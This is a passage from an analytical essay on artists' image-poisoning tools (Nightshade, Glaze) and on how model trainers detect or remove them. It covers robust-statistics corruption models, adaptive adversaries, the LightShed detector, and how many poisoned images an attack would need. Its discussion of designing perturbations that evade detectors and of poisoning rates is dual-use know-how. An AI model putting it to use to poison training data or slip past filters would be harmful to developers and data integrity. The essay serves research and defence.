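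The assumption that members are a random sample of the population matters more. Battiloro and colleagues call it neutrality. They show that their bounds still hold if the members' original data differ from the population's by a total variation distance of up to φ, with a correction that grows in proportion to φ. For artists, φ could be large. If half of the "dragon" pictures on the web are photographs of toys and screenshots of games, and tool users post only paintings, φ is at least 0.5, and the correction would probably be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

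The goals also differ, since a freelancer wants a particular label, while an artist who uses Nightshade mostly wants the generator to stop drawing good dragons. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) adds a goal closer to the artist's, called signal unplanting, in which the collective tries to prevent the classifier from linking a signal to a certain label. The Nightshade experiments measured success in much the same way, though the software works by planting a replacement.

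Gauthier and colleagues found that their guarantee rises in steps as the collective grows. How hard it is for each version of the signal to take effect depends on how often it appears in the altered data and how strongly everyone else's data support another label, so a collective of a given size may succeed with some versions and have no effect with others. Nightshade's effect should likewise vary between concepts with different amounts of clean data.

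Finally, artists who choose different tags are really several collectives. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) explored the case of two groups with simulations, and Karan and colleagues then proved a bound for it. With a perfect classifier, a second group lowers the first group's guarantee by

(α_2/α_1)·P_2(X_1)·Δ_12

where α_1 and α_2 are the sizes of the groups, P_2(X_1) is the share of the second group's data that carries the first group's signal, and Δ_12 measures how strongly those data favour a different label. Two groups that push "dog" towards "cat" and "castle" towards "train" hardly overlap, so the term is close to zero. If the second group pushes "husky" towards "cow", the overlap is large and so is the loss.

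The same bound applies when members make mistakes. Karan and colleagues had part of a collective insert the wrong character into their CVs or put it in the wrong place, and in some tests the success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A 0.25% collective in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a 0.5% collective in which 40% did. Artists who use Nightshade avoid this kind of mistake in the pixels, but they can still choose an odd tag.

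Battiloro and colleagues extend the theory to any number of collectives, so each tag can count as one. A second collective can help or hurt the first, depending on which labels its data support. But they measure success only by each collective's own target, so the theory doesn't cover the general breakdown that researchers saw when they poisoned hundreds of concepts.

### The best fit, and why one rate is not enough

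Algorithmic collective action is the best starting point if we drop neutrality and give each concept its own contamination rate. The resulting formula for P′_c describes tool users who replace their own pictures, all use the same map, and may differ from everyone else. Class-conditional label noise describes the map's effect on the data inside a vulnerable encoder. For guarantees, a trainer can use the theorems for total variation contamination at rate ε_c, or the more conservative ones for nasty noise. Huber contamination and malicious noise are safe substitutes only when the tool users' work resembles everyone else's.

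The concept "fantasy" shows why the rate has to be separate for each concept. It has 282,000 related pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, or 0.047% of the total. By the 2% rule, which remains an untested extrapolation at this scale, spoiling it would take 5,640 poisoned images, or 0.00094% of the dataset. "Portrait" would need about 394,000, seventy times as many. (The rule comes from experiments that added pictures. If artists replaced their own, 5,529 would produce the same ratio of poisoned to clean, so at this level the difference in numbers is trivial.)

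The same 5,640 images would have very different effects depending on their target:

| Target concept | Clean related pictures | Poisoned images relative to clean ones | Share of the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 72,000 | 7.8% | 0.00094% |
| fantasy | 282,000 | 2.0% | 0.00094% |
| neon | 5.6 million | 0.10% | 0.00094% |
| portrait | 19.7 million | 0.029% | 0.00094% |

A trainer who knew only the global rate in the last column could not tell a ruined concept from an untouched one. Ranking two attacks by global rate can even put them in the wrong order. If artists poisoned 300,000 portraits, they would contaminate 0.05% of the dataset, over fifty times as much as the attack on "fantasy". But 300,000 is only 1.5% of the number of clean portraits, so by the 2% rule this attack would fail even though the smaller one would succeed.

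Guarantees based on a global rate have the same weakness, because they limit the average error. At a global rate of 0.00094%, the limit of 2ε for nasty noise is about 0.0019%. If people requested concepts as often as they appear in the dataset, a generator could stay within that limit and still fail on every prompt for a concept with fewer than about 11,000 pictures, which could include a niche style.

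Separate rates for each concept are harder to work with than a single rate. A picture captioned "fantasy portrait" counts towards both concepts, so the rates overlap and a trainer can't simply add them up. Because poison spreads to neighbouring concepts, ε_c for "husky" must also include some of the pictures tagged "dog". Semantic frequency only partly accounts for this, because the poison also spreads to concepts outside the measure's cut-off for related concepts.

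## What it means that the poisoners do not adapt

Artists who use Nightshade cannot adapt to the training sample, because they don't know which pictures a crawler has collected. They also cannot adapt to the trainer's defence, because they cannot change a picture that someone has already copied. In theory, not seeing the sample weakens a poisoner only a little. Having to act before the trainer chooses a defence is a much greater disadvantage, and the standard corruption models leave it out.

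### Adapting to the sample

An oblivious adversary chooses the corruption before the training sample is drawn, while an adaptive one chooses it after seeing the sample. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare two adversaries that differ only in this way. In the oblivious model, total variation contamination at rate ε, the trainer gets n independent draws from the corrupted distribution. In the adaptive model, nasty noise, the adversary looks at n clean draws and then changes up to εn of them.

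The trainer could use either model for a guarantee against artists, so it matters how far apart they are.

For some methods, an adaptive adversary can do much more than an oblivious one. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that receives a long list of coin flips and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can bias the coin, but this hardly changes how often the program answers "yes". An adaptive adversary can count the heads and turn over at most 50 coins to force either answer.

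Subsampling removes this advantage. The trainer collects m examples, many more than the n the method needs, and runs the method on n of them chosen at random. The adversary can still control the number of heads in the full list, but not the number in the random sample.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that subsampling works for every method if the adversary can only add examples. They also found that a large class of methods, called statistical-query methods, needs no subsampling. These methods use the data only through approximate averages, such as the share of examples with some property. Generator training is loosely similar because each step averages over a batch, but it uses the exact values from a small batch, so the proof doesn't cover it.

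The general case remained a conjecture until Blanc and Valiant proved it. Their theorem covers any method and any rule about which changes the adversary may make. Let d be the largest number of versions of one example that the rule allows, including the original. The trainer collects

m = O(n⁴ · (ln d)² / τ⁴)

examples and runs the method on a random n of them. Now take any test of the result, such as whether an estimate is off by more than 5%. The highest probability of failure that an adaptive adversary can cause is then within τ of the highest that an oblivious adversary could cause with the original method and n examples.

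The proof builds on a simple case in which the examples are fair coin flips and the adversary may change half of them. An adaptive adversary can turn over every coin showing the rarer side, so that the list is all heads half of the time and all tails the other half. Independent draws from a single distribution can't produce this pattern. But an oblivious adversary can get the same result by tossing a coin beforehand to choose between "always heads" and "always tails". Blanc and Valiant show that after subsampling, every adaptive adversary comes close to an oblivious one who chooses a distribution at random. At least one of the distributions it chooses from must do as much harm as the random choice does on average, so an oblivious adversary can use that one every time.

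### What artists lose by not seeing it

An adversary who can only choose whether to run Nightshade on a picture has d = 2. One who could replace a 512 × 512 pixel picture with any other of that size would have a ln d of about 4.4 million, since each of its 786,432 colour values can take 256 levels.

Even with d = 2, the guarantee requires far more pictures than the method uses. If τ is 0.1 and we ignore the constant factor, the 282,000 pictures related to "fantasy" in LAION-Aesthetic would be enough for a method that uses two pictures, and all 600 million would be enough for one that uses 18. Nobody can train a generator on 18 pictures, so the theorem is useful for comparing adversaries but not for training.

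Some of this added difficulty is unavoidable. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies how to decide whether the centre of a bell curve has moved. In some versions of the problem, n examples are enough against an oblivious adversary, but an adaptive one raises the requirement to roughly n^(4/3). The paper also gives strong evidence that this gap disappears for methods that run in reasonable time.

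The gap is wider when the task is to estimate how many different values a source can produce. With a million possible values, roughly a thousand examples are enough against an oblivious adversary who removes some of them, because the trainer can estimate the answer from the number of repeats. An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats, so the trainer needs on the order of a million examples.

The equivalence between oblivious and adaptive adversaries can fail altogether when there are infinitely many possible examples. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions that a trainer can learn when an oblivious adversary adds examples, but not when an adaptive one does, however much data there is. They call the problem somewhat contrived. There are finitely many digital pictures of a given size,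 so this result doesn't rule out the equivalence for them.

Being oblivious therefore makes artists only a little weaker in theory, so a company gains little protection from keeping its dataset secret. Blanc and Valiant make this point about private data in general.

The equivalence also helps explain the gap between malicious and nasty noise that Blanc, Huang and colleagues found in 2025. Malicious noise is equivalent to Huber's model, in which the adversary can only add examples, while nasty noise is equivalent to total variation contamination, in which it can also remove them. The gap must therefore come mainly from the nasty adversary's power to remove clean examples rather than from its ability to see the sample. Artists have some of that power, because a poisoned picture replaces its clean original.

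Artists are much weaker than the oblivious adversary for other reasons. Lechner and colleagues define that adversary as one that knows the clean distribution and the trainer's method and can choose the most harmful corruption its budget allows. An artist knows neither and can choose only a tag and two settings for their own pictures.

### The trainer moves second

A guarantee against a whole class of adversaries requires the trainer to commit to one method that works against all of them. An adversary who knows the method can then choose the worst corruption for it. With artists, the order is reversed. The artist publishes a picture, the trainer copies it, and the trainer then picks a method, perhaps years later. If L(A, T) is the trainer's error when it uses method A on data poisoned with tool T, then

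max over T of min over A of L(A, T) ≤ min over A of max over T of L(A, T)

The left side is the error when the trainer moves second, and the right side is the error when the trainer commits first. The inequality always holds, so a guarantee proved for a trainer who commits first is also valid against artists, but it may be far too pessimistic.

Moving second doesn't always protect the trainer. Lechner and colleagues describe an adversary that defeats every method, even one designed with that adversary in mind, because it makes samples from very different clean distributions look alike. Nightshade can't hide what a picture shows in this way, since artists want their work to look the same to people. If a person can still see a dog, the picture still contains enough information to identify it, and a better encoder could in principle extract that information.

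The argument about the order of moves comes from research on facial recognition. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied Fawkes, the Chicago group's earlier program, and a similar tool called LowKey. Both alter the photographs people post so that a recognition system trained on them will fail to identify the same people in new, unaltered photographs.

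Earlier evaluations treated poisoning as a single exchange in which a user perturbs some photographs and a company trains on them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe it as a game with many rounds, in which the company keeps every photograph it collects. Once the company finds a training method that resists an old version of the tool, it can apply that method to the old photographs and ignore newer ones. Faces change slowly, so the old photographs are still useful. The company never has to defeat the latest version, so better tools don't lead to an arms race.

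"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" tests two ways for a company to exploit the fact that users can't change photographs it has already collected. The experiments used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, one celebrity stood in for the user, and all of that person's photographs in the training data were perturbed. The tools worked well against an ordinary system, with an error rate between 55% and 77% for people who used them, compared with 8% for those who did not.

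First, the researchers adapted the system to the tools. They ran the tools on photographs of half the celebrities and trained the feature extractor to recognise each person in both the clean and perturbed versions. The error rate for protected users then fell to that of the average user. The researchers only needed to run the tools, not to know how they worked. They note that a company might even train on both versions by accident, since many people have both clean and perturbed photographs online.

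The other strategy was to wait for newer models. The first Fawkes release, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one extractor, the one it was built to fool. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on a newer extractor and also fooled several others. But it failed against MagFace, published a month earlier, and against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the adapted CLIP. The developers of these newer models were not trying to resist Fawkes or LowKey.

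Someone could still design a perturbation to fool CLIP, but that perturbation would have to work on later models too.

Hönig and colleagues apply the argument to art, and their results suggest that a mimic may not even have to wait. Their most successful method for removing the perturbations added by Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth used only techniques that predate those tools. They also point out that a tool has to protect every artist who relies on it, while a mimic can try several methods and keep whichever works best on one artist. Artists have no way of checking how well they are protected.

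Neither group tested Nightshade, and the argument applies to it less directly. A tool that protects someone's face or style fails permanently once a company can read the old pictures. Nightshade is meant to make scraping expensive, so it can still serve its purpose if it forces a company to delay or retrain a model, even if the company eventually overcomes the poison.

A company that wants a generator to draw dogs can rely on old pictures, but for a character invented last year it has to use recent ones, which may carry the latest perturbation.

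### How the tools adapt

Individual artists don't respond to defences, but their software can. The Chicago team has released several versions of Glaze and two of Nightshade.

| Version | Released | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Nightshade 1.0 | January 2024 | First release |
| Glaze 1.1.1 | February 2024 | Fixes a bug that left extra visible marks |
| Nightshade 1.0.2 | April 2024 | Fixes a fault with graphics hardware on Macs |
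| Glaze 2.0 | April 2024 | Gives stronger protection against several Stable Diffusion models, with less visible changes |
| Glaze 2.1 | Mid-2024 | Adds resistance to the attack by Hönig and colleagues |
| Glaze 2.2 | After 2.1 | Supports newer Nvidia cards |

The details of the February and April Glaze updates come from Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024). It lists the April changes under version 1.1.1, but they match the release that CG Channel reported that month in *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0*.

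Glaze 2.1 is the clearest case of adaptation. Hönig and colleagues had tested version 1.1.1, and version 2.0 came out after they finished their user study. They found that neither 2.0 nor an updated Mist stopped their methods. They told the developers before publishing, and the Glaze Project, the Chicago team behind Glaze, responded with 2.1, which it describes as "short term tweaks" to 2.0. The team says the attack still has a stronger effect on pictures with clear colours and smooth surfaces, and on styles that base models already know well, such as anime. It planned a stronger update, but the only change Glaze's home page mentions for 2.2 is new hardware support.

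The University of Chicago's download page lists only the first release of Nightshade and the Mac fix, neither of which was a response to an attack. Yet LightShed, an attack that TU Darmstadt announced in June 2025, works against both Nightshade and Glaze. The LightShed researchers offered to work with others on stronger protection.

The developers could respond to Hönig and colleagues because academics usually disclose their attacks. A company that finds a way round Glaze or Nightshade has no reason to tell anyone, so the developers can adapt the tools only to defences that become public. The Glaze Project keeps Glaze's source code closed to make tailored attacks harder, but Hönig and colleagues worked without the code, by running the Windows program on the pictures they needed.

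Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest another way to make adaptation harder for the trainer. A tool could give each user a secret random element, so that a model trained to resist one person's perturbations would not resist another's. They call designing such a tool an open problem, and think it would still fail against a company that waits. The approach would also be a poor fit for Nightshade, because the poison is strongest when every artist pushes a concept towards the same destination.

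The Glaze Project accepts, citing Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, that its protection is not permanent, but it disagrees with Hönig and colleagues about whether such a tool is worth releasing. It compares Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and it expects artists to treat their pictures again when a new version comes out. The comparison fails at an important point, because an antivirus update protects the computer it runs on, whereas a Glaze update does nothing for the copies scrapers already have. Even if an artist replaces a picture everywhere they posted it, an internet archive may still hold the old one.

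The team also argues, more convincingly, that artists are losing work now, and that a tool that stops some mimics this year helps them even if it fails later. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust the tool may publish art they would otherwise have kept offline. Whether the benefit outweighs this risk depends on how many artists publish more because of Glaze, which neither side has measured.

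### A dataset of mixed versions

Updating a tool doesn't change old copies of pictures, so a large dataset will contain pictures treated with several versions. Mixing versions ruined Fawkes's protection. Version 1.0 had completely fooled one extractor, but when half of a user's photographs carried its perturbation and half carried the first version's, the error rate on that extractor was only 6%.

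The facial recognition result probably overstates the problem for artists. That system looked for the single most similar photograph in its collection, so a few weakly protected ones were enough to identify someone. An image generator learns from all of an artist's pictures together, and in the Glaze group's own tests, protection mostly held when only a quarter of the pictures carried the perturbation. No one seems to have tested a mixture of Glaze versions. Nightshade's only update fixed a hardware fault, so its perturbations have probably stayed the same.

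### Planning for the remover

If artists can't respond to a defence later, a tool could try to anticipate it. Wu and colleagues did this for JPEG compression, which stopped their attack on captioning models until they simulated the compression while searching for the perturbation.

Anticipating removal by a generative model is harder. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, removed perturbations by giving ordinary image-editing models a prompt such as "Denoise the image". Then, acting as defenders, they built the remover into two protection schemes, neither of which is an artist's tool like Glaze or Nightshade.

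One was UnGANable, which perturbs photographs of faces so that a type of image generator can't be used to manipulate them. For 17 photographs whose protection they had already broken, the researchers computed new perturbations step by step, running the remover after each step so that the next could account for its effect. Removal still succeeded on 83% of the photographs. The search had improved steadily without the remover, but with it, progress stopped after about four steps.

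The other scheme, SIREN, adds a hidden mark to pictures that carries over into the output of a model trained on them, so the owner can show the pictures were used. Even when the marks were designed to survive the remover, removal reduced the detection rate from 0.99 to 0.00.

Seventeen photographs are a small sample, and the stalled search suggests that the optimisation method may be at fault. A better method might produce perturbations that survive this remover. They would still have to survive removers that don't exist yet, because the defender, as the researchers put it, "has only one chance to protect the images". In most of their tests, newer and larger models removed protections more effectively.

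### Versions and dates in the formal model

A corruption model for artists therefore needs to record when things happen. In the formula for a concept's training pairs, the single tool T becomes a set of versions T_v. Each has a weight w_v, the share of the poisoned pairs that carry its perturbation, and T#S_c becomes

Σ w_v · T_v#S_c,v

where S_c,v is the distribution of the pairs treated with version v, as they were before treatment. The weights depend on when the trainer collected the pictures and how quickly artists updated their software. They stay fixed once the dataset is complete.

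The model also needs the set of methods M_t available to the trainer at time t. If D is a dataset that the trainer has already collected, the least harm it can do is

H_t(D) = min over A in M_t of L(A, D)

where L(A, D) is the error of a model trained on D with method A. New methods join M_t and old ones remain available, so H_t(D) can fall over time but never rise. This assumes that the trainer keeps the data and can tell which method works best. For a company that doesn't know its data is poisoned, or can't afford the best method, the actual harm may stay well above the minimum.

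A new version of the tool can make new pictures more harmful than the old ones, but its developers can design it only against the methods in M_t that they know about.

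## Can a model trainer detect the poisoned images

Researchers have now trained a detector that separates Nightshade's poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly. Nightshade's developers had designed the tool to resist detection, because a trainer who can recognise a poisoned image can leave it out of the training set. In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023), Shan said they had made it very hard to separate the bad data on artists' websites from the good, which was fair given the filters available at the time.

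### The filters of 2024

Shan and colleagues tried several filters on their own poison, using 300 poisoned images for each attacked concept.

The first filter discards the image-caption pairs on which a clean model makes the largest prediction errors. These pairs are suspect because Nightshade depends on large errors. The filter caught 47% of the poisoned images and wrongly discarded 10% of the clean ones. It missed the rest because scraped data contains so many odd pictures and careless captions that large errors are common among clean pairs too. About 159 of the 300 poisoned images survived, enough that the attack's success rate fell by less than 5%.

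The second filter discards pairs whose picture and caption match poorly according to a model such as CLIP. It also caught 47% of the poisoned images at a false positive rate of 10%, whereas it had caught 89% in the crude attack with false captions. The group argued that a matching model mostly captures what a picture shows, while a generator's encoder has to preserve enough fine detail to rebuild the picture, so a perturbation aimed at the encoder hardly affects the match. They thought a trainer might do better with a matching model customised for this poison, but they did not build one.

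A trainer can also watch for concepts that suddenly become more common. The group drew pairs of random samples from LAION-5B, each with 500,000 pictures, and found that about a fifth of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30% between the two. Adding 300 poisoned images usually changed a concept's frequency by less than that, so a trainer couldn't distinguish the change from ordinary variation. Artists are even harder to catch this way than the attacker in the experiment, because they replace their own pictures instead of adding new ones, which leaves the concept's frequency unchanged.

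The last filter looks for outlying gradients. A training example's gradient describes how that example would change the model's weights, and a poisoned example might have an unusual one. This filter caught less than 32% of the poisoned examples, probably because the gradients of clean examples are also large and varied. Nightshade's strength seems to come from the consistency of many poisoned examples, which a search for individual outliers does not measure.

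Combining filters would help only a little. If the first two made their mistakes independently, using both would catch 72% of the poisoned images and discard 19% of the clean ones.

### Learning the perturbation itself

These filters all look for a side effect of poisoning, such as a large error or a poor match. LightShed, the detector by Foerster and colleagues, looks for the perturbation itself, which is possible because the tools are public. A trainer can download Nightshade and run it on clean pictures to make as many matching pairs, x and x + δ, as they like. Even if each picture took 20 minutes, a hundred rented computers could make 10,000 pairs in a day and a half.

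The pairs are used to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input in a narrow middle layer and then builds an output from the compressed version. Autoencoders usually learn to reproduce their input, but this one learns to output only an estimate, δ̂, of the perturbation δ, so its output for a clean picture should be blank.

The next step turns the output into a yes or no. LightShed computes its Shannon entropy,

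H(δ̂) = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the output that has the value i. A completely blank output has an entropy of zero, and the more varied the output, the higher the entropy. LightShed flags the picture as poisoned if H(δ̂) exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.07 by default. That is a sensitive setting. An output that was blank except for a second value in one pixel out of a hundred would have an entropy of 0.08 and would already count as poison. (LightShed can then subtract δ̂ from the picture to remove the perturbation.)

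Descriptions of the method often say that the tools' perturbations have *low* entropy, which can be confusing. In their earlier paper, Martin and colleagues explain that LightShed relies on the assumption that a perturbation is more regular than the picture underneath it, which is why a network can learn to reproduce it. The perturbation still has much higher entropy than a blank, and the entropy threshold separates these two.

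Foerster and colleagues report detecting 99.98% of Nightshade-poisoned images with no false positives. They also report that a single trained model can recognise the perturbations of several tools. Foerster told Fast Company Middle East, "It looks different from image to image, obviously, but it's still the same process" (*Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*).

A detection rate of 99.98% requires a test of at least 4,000 poisoned images, because one miss in a smaller set would round to a lower rate. Even a test of about 5,000 would leave the true miss rate uncertain. If that rate were 0.1%, five times the measured one, the test would still produce at most one miss about 4% of the time. The perfect score on clean pictures is similarly uncertain. Finding no false positives among 5,000 clean pictures, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.06%.

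Nightshade's uniformity makes it effective but also makes its images easier to detect. The University of Chicago lists only a Mac fix since the first release, so a detector trained on today's version probably works on nearly every Nightshade image artists have posted.

### What else sets off the detector

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, Martin, Chan and Ma of the University of California, Davis, studied how LightShed classifies images. They used the original trained detector with its original threshold. The paper builds on their December 2025 preprint.

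Some of the study's detection rates look much worse than 99.98%. For these tests, the researchers took perturbation patterns made by Glaze, by Nightshade and by both in sequence, along with three kinds of random noise. They laid each pattern over a single clean picture through masks that weakened it by different amounts in different places. They used six masks at eight strengths each, and the reported rates are consistent with 48 composites per pattern.

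| Pattern laid over the clean picture | Average entropy of LightShed's output | Flagged as poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 2.460 | 100% |
| Nightshade | 1.271 | 93.8% |
| Fine Gaussian noise | 2.418 | 77.1% |
| Glaze | 0.908 | 50.0% |
| Gaussian noise enlarged twofold | 0.164 | 41.7% |
| Gaussian noise enlarged fourfold | 0.002 | 0% |

The 93.8% is 45 of 48 composites. It is not a detection rate for artists' Nightshade pictures, because the masks weakened the perturbation, which had also been separated from the picture it was made for. At the faintest mask setting, LightShed flagged only 31% of all composites, so the three Nightshade composites it missed were probably among the faintest. The result is therefore consistent with near-perfect detection at full strength. But it suggests that detection gets worse as the perturbation gets weaker, which matters for artists who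 choose Nightshade's low-intensity setting.

The figure for Glaze is harder to explain, since Glaze's patterns went through the same masks. The average entropy for Glaze composites is 13 times the threshold, yet half of them fell below it, so the detector must have responded strongly to some and hardly at all to others. One sentence in the paper lists Glaze among the most detectable patterns, but the paper's figures contradict it. Following the developers' advice to run Nightshade before Glaze seems to make detection easier, since LightShed flagged every composite made that way.

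LightShed flagged fine Gaussian noise 77.1% of the time, even though the noise is random speckle that poisons nothing. The detector evidently responds to any fine texture that doesn't belong to the picture, which could include film grain, the speckle in photographs taken in poor light, or an illustrator's paper-texture overlay. Nobody appears to have published LightShed's false positive rate on such pictures, so a trainer would need to measure it before relying on the perfect score.

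LightShed also failed to detect any of the noise with larger blotches. A tool could in principle exploit this by spreading its perturbation in broad, soft patches, and Pleimling and colleagues recommend research on such low-frequency perturbations. But the tool would still have to shift the image's features in the generator's encoder, and broad patches are easy to see on a plain background.

A second part of the study used nine base pictures in four versions each: untouched, Glazed, Nightshaded and treated with both. As in the preprint, the pictures grouped by subject inside the detector. Within each group, the clean and Nightshaded versions were separate, while pictures treated with both tools overlapped with the Glazed ones. The second and third layers responded most strongly to perturbations, and the deeper layers hardly responded. This fits a detector that relies on local texture and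 makes little use of the subject. Nine pictures are too few to show how reliable these results are, particularly since they came from a pool of digital illustrations and stylised 3D renders.

### Could a redesigned perturbation escape?

The Davis group also built a perturbation meant to lack the regularities that LightShed learns. They measured how much detail each part of a picture contains, then put fine random noise in the busy areas and coarser noise in the smooth ones, with random settings that changed from picture to picture. The altered picture was

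p = i + e · D · m

where i is the clean picture, e the map of local detail, D the blend of fine and coarse noise, and m a cloudy mask that makes the noise uneven.

LightShed caught these perturbations less often than Nightshade's and more often than Glaze's. Adding randomness in the places the researchers chose was therefore not enough to evade LightShed, even though it had never seen the new design. The test also left out the harder part of the problem, because the noise was not designed to poison a model. The researchers describe it as a probe of the detector, not a protection method. A real tool would have to avoid detection while also moving the picture's features towards a cat's.

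Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue in *Pick your Poison* that attackers who poison image classifiers can make their poison more robust against a trainer's attempts to repair the model only by making it easier to detect, and vice versa. Artists who use Nightshade probably face a similar trade-off, and unlike most attackers, they also want their pictures to look good. According to Fast Company Middle East, a poison would have to be far more random to block tools like LightShed, which could make the picture unrecognisable.

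Nightshade's developers could also include a detector in the search for δ, so that the program looks for perturbations the detector misses. The LightShed project releases its code on request for research, so Nightshade's developers could presumably get a copy. But a company can train its own detector and keep it private. When the new version of Nightshade comes out, the company can download it and retrain the detector.

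### Why an invisible change can be easy to detect

A program can reliably find a change that people can barely see. Suppose a tool rounded each of a picture's 786,432 colour values to an even number. No value would change by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and nobody would notice. A program that checked whether every value was even would catch every treated picture and almost never flag a clean photograph.

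Total variation distance makes this precise. Let P be the distribution of poisoned images and Q the distribution of clean ones. Any detector amounts to a set A of pictures that it flags. Its true positive rate is P(A), the probability that a poisoned image falls in the set, and its false positive rate is Q(A). Total variation distance is the largest such gap for any set, so

TPR − FPR = P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

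No detector can beat this limit, regardless of its design or how much data it was trained on. The best possible detector reaches the limit by flagging every image that is more probable under P than under Q.

The bound also means that the distance between the distributions, TV(P, Q), is at least a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The filters of 2024 had a true positive rate of 47% and a false positive rate of 10%, which showed only that the distance was at least 0.37. Those rates set no upper limit, so the filters' failure was not evidence that the poison was hard to detect by other means. LightShed's result puts the distance at 0.9998 or more, out of a maximum of 1, for pictures like those in its test.

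A simplified calculation shows how small changes add up. Suppose that each colour value in clean pictures varied independently around a known average, with standard deviation σ, and that a tool shifted every value up or down by 0.01σ in a known pattern. A detector that saw a single value could do almost nothing, since the total variation distance for one value is only 0.004. But a detector can compare all d values with the pattern and add up the results. The totals for clean and treated pictures are then two bell curves whose centres lie

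Δ = 0.01 · √d

standard deviations apart. For d = 786,432, Δ is 8.9. The total variation distance between two such curves is 2N(Δ/2) − 1, where N(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, and here it comes to 0.99999.

Detection is harder with real pictures. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so they provide less separate evidence than the calculation assumes, and Nightshade's pattern differs from picture to picture. The detector has to learn what kinds of pattern the program makes, which is why an unlimited supply of examples is so useful. Resizing and compression on a gallery site could also bring P and Q closer together. Martin and colleagues say LightShed can handle moderate processing, and a trainer can apply the same compression to the training pairs first.

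If 2% of dragon pictures are poisoned, the distribution of all dragon pictures moves by at most 0.02, even when each poisoned image is easy to recognise. The theorems of robust statistics depend on this distance between whole datasets, not on the distance between individual pictures. In the proof that no method can have an error below the order of ε, the poisoned fraction, the adversary adds examples that would be ordinary if the truth were slightly different. A trainer can't filter them out, because nothing about any single example marks it as false.

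Nightshade's images do carry such a mark. If a filter with known error rates treats all clean pictures alike, a contamination rate of ε falls to

ε′ = ε(1 − TPR) / [ε(1 − TPR) + (1 − ε)(1 − FPR)]

If the poisoning rate started at 2%, the filters of 2024 would lower it to 1.2%, and a detector with LightShed's reported rates would lower it to 0.0004%. The worst-case theorems still apply after filtering, but with such a detector the poisoning rate would be 5,000 times lower.

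Filtering leaves the trainer with R_c, the pictures from people who didn't use the tool. The trainer still loses the tool users' pictures, which would have been in the dataset without the tool. If nearly all the ink-wash dragon pictures carry a perturbation, a perfect detector removes nearly all of them.

### How much poison would have to get in

By the 2% rule, spoiling "fantasy" in a dataset of 600 million pictures takes about 5,640 poisoned images. With a filter in place, that many have to survive it, so the number that must enter the scrape is

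5,640 / (1 − TPR)

| Filter | Poisoned images caught | Images that must enter the scrape | Clean pictures discarded from 600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5,640 | 0 |
| High error or caption match | 47% | 10,600 | 60 million |
| LightShed, at the rate for masked Nightshade patterns | 93.8% | 91,000 | Not measured |
| LightShed, at its reported rate | 99.98% | 28 million | None at the reported rate |

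The 2024 filters hardly matter here, since they slightly less than double the number of poisoned pictures artists need, to about 9,600. The number doesn't fully double because a filter that also discards a tenth of the clean fantasy pictures reduces the amount of poison needed. At LightShed's reported rate, artists would need a hundred poisoned fantasy pictures for every clean one. If Nightshade has about two million downloads, each download would have to lead to 14 poisoned fantasy pictures in the scrape.

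The ratio of a hundred poisoned images to each clean one is the same for every concept, since it is 2% divided by the miss rate of 0.02%. Niche concepts therefore lose much of the advantage that made them good targets. "Alien" has only 72,000 related clean images, but spoiling it would still take 7.2 million poisoned ones.

The figure of 28 million is very sensitive to small changes in the miss rate. A test of about 5,000 pictures would make a miss rate of 0.1% unlikely but not rule it out, and at that rate the figure falls to 5.6 million. At 1% it is 564,000, and at 5% about 113,000, which a large community of artists might conceivably produce. Weak settings, unusual styles and processing by websites could all raise the miss rate outside the laboratory. However, pictures that escape detection because their perturbation is faint will probably also be weaker poison, so artists would need more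 of them.

A trainer who cares about a particular concept can also filter images of it more strictly, for example by lowering the threshold for flagging pictures captioned "fantasy" and accepting more false positives.

### What the filter costs the trainer

Poisoned images are so rare that false positives can easily outnumber them. In the second row of the table, the filter catches about 5,000 poisoned images and discards 60 million clean ones, or 12,000 for each poisoned image. Even with a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would discard 60,000 clean images.

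The harm from false positives depends on which pictures are removed. Trainers already discard most of what they scrape, and losing a random tenth of the remainder would matter little, but false positives are not random. A filter for high error removes the unusual pictures from which a generator learns rare subjects. If LightShed misclassifies grain as poison, it would remove grainy photographs and leave smooth ones.

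Checking the pictures would probably take little computing time, because LightShed needs only one pass through a network for each picture. Assuming one graphics card could check 100 pictures a second, 600 million would take about 1,700 hours. That is around 1% of the 150,000 hours it took to train the first Stable Diffusion. The trainer would also have to make training pairs for each new tool or version, but could use the resulting detector on every later dataset.

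According to Scientific American, Zhao hopes Nightshade will lead companies to buy licences. That depends on scraped data being slow or expensive to clean. If filtering adds about 1% to the cost of a training run, Nightshade gives a company little financial reason to prefer licences. The incentive would be stronger for a small developer without the staff to build a detector, or for a company that needs the pictures the filter removes.

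### Is a dropped image a successful opt-out?

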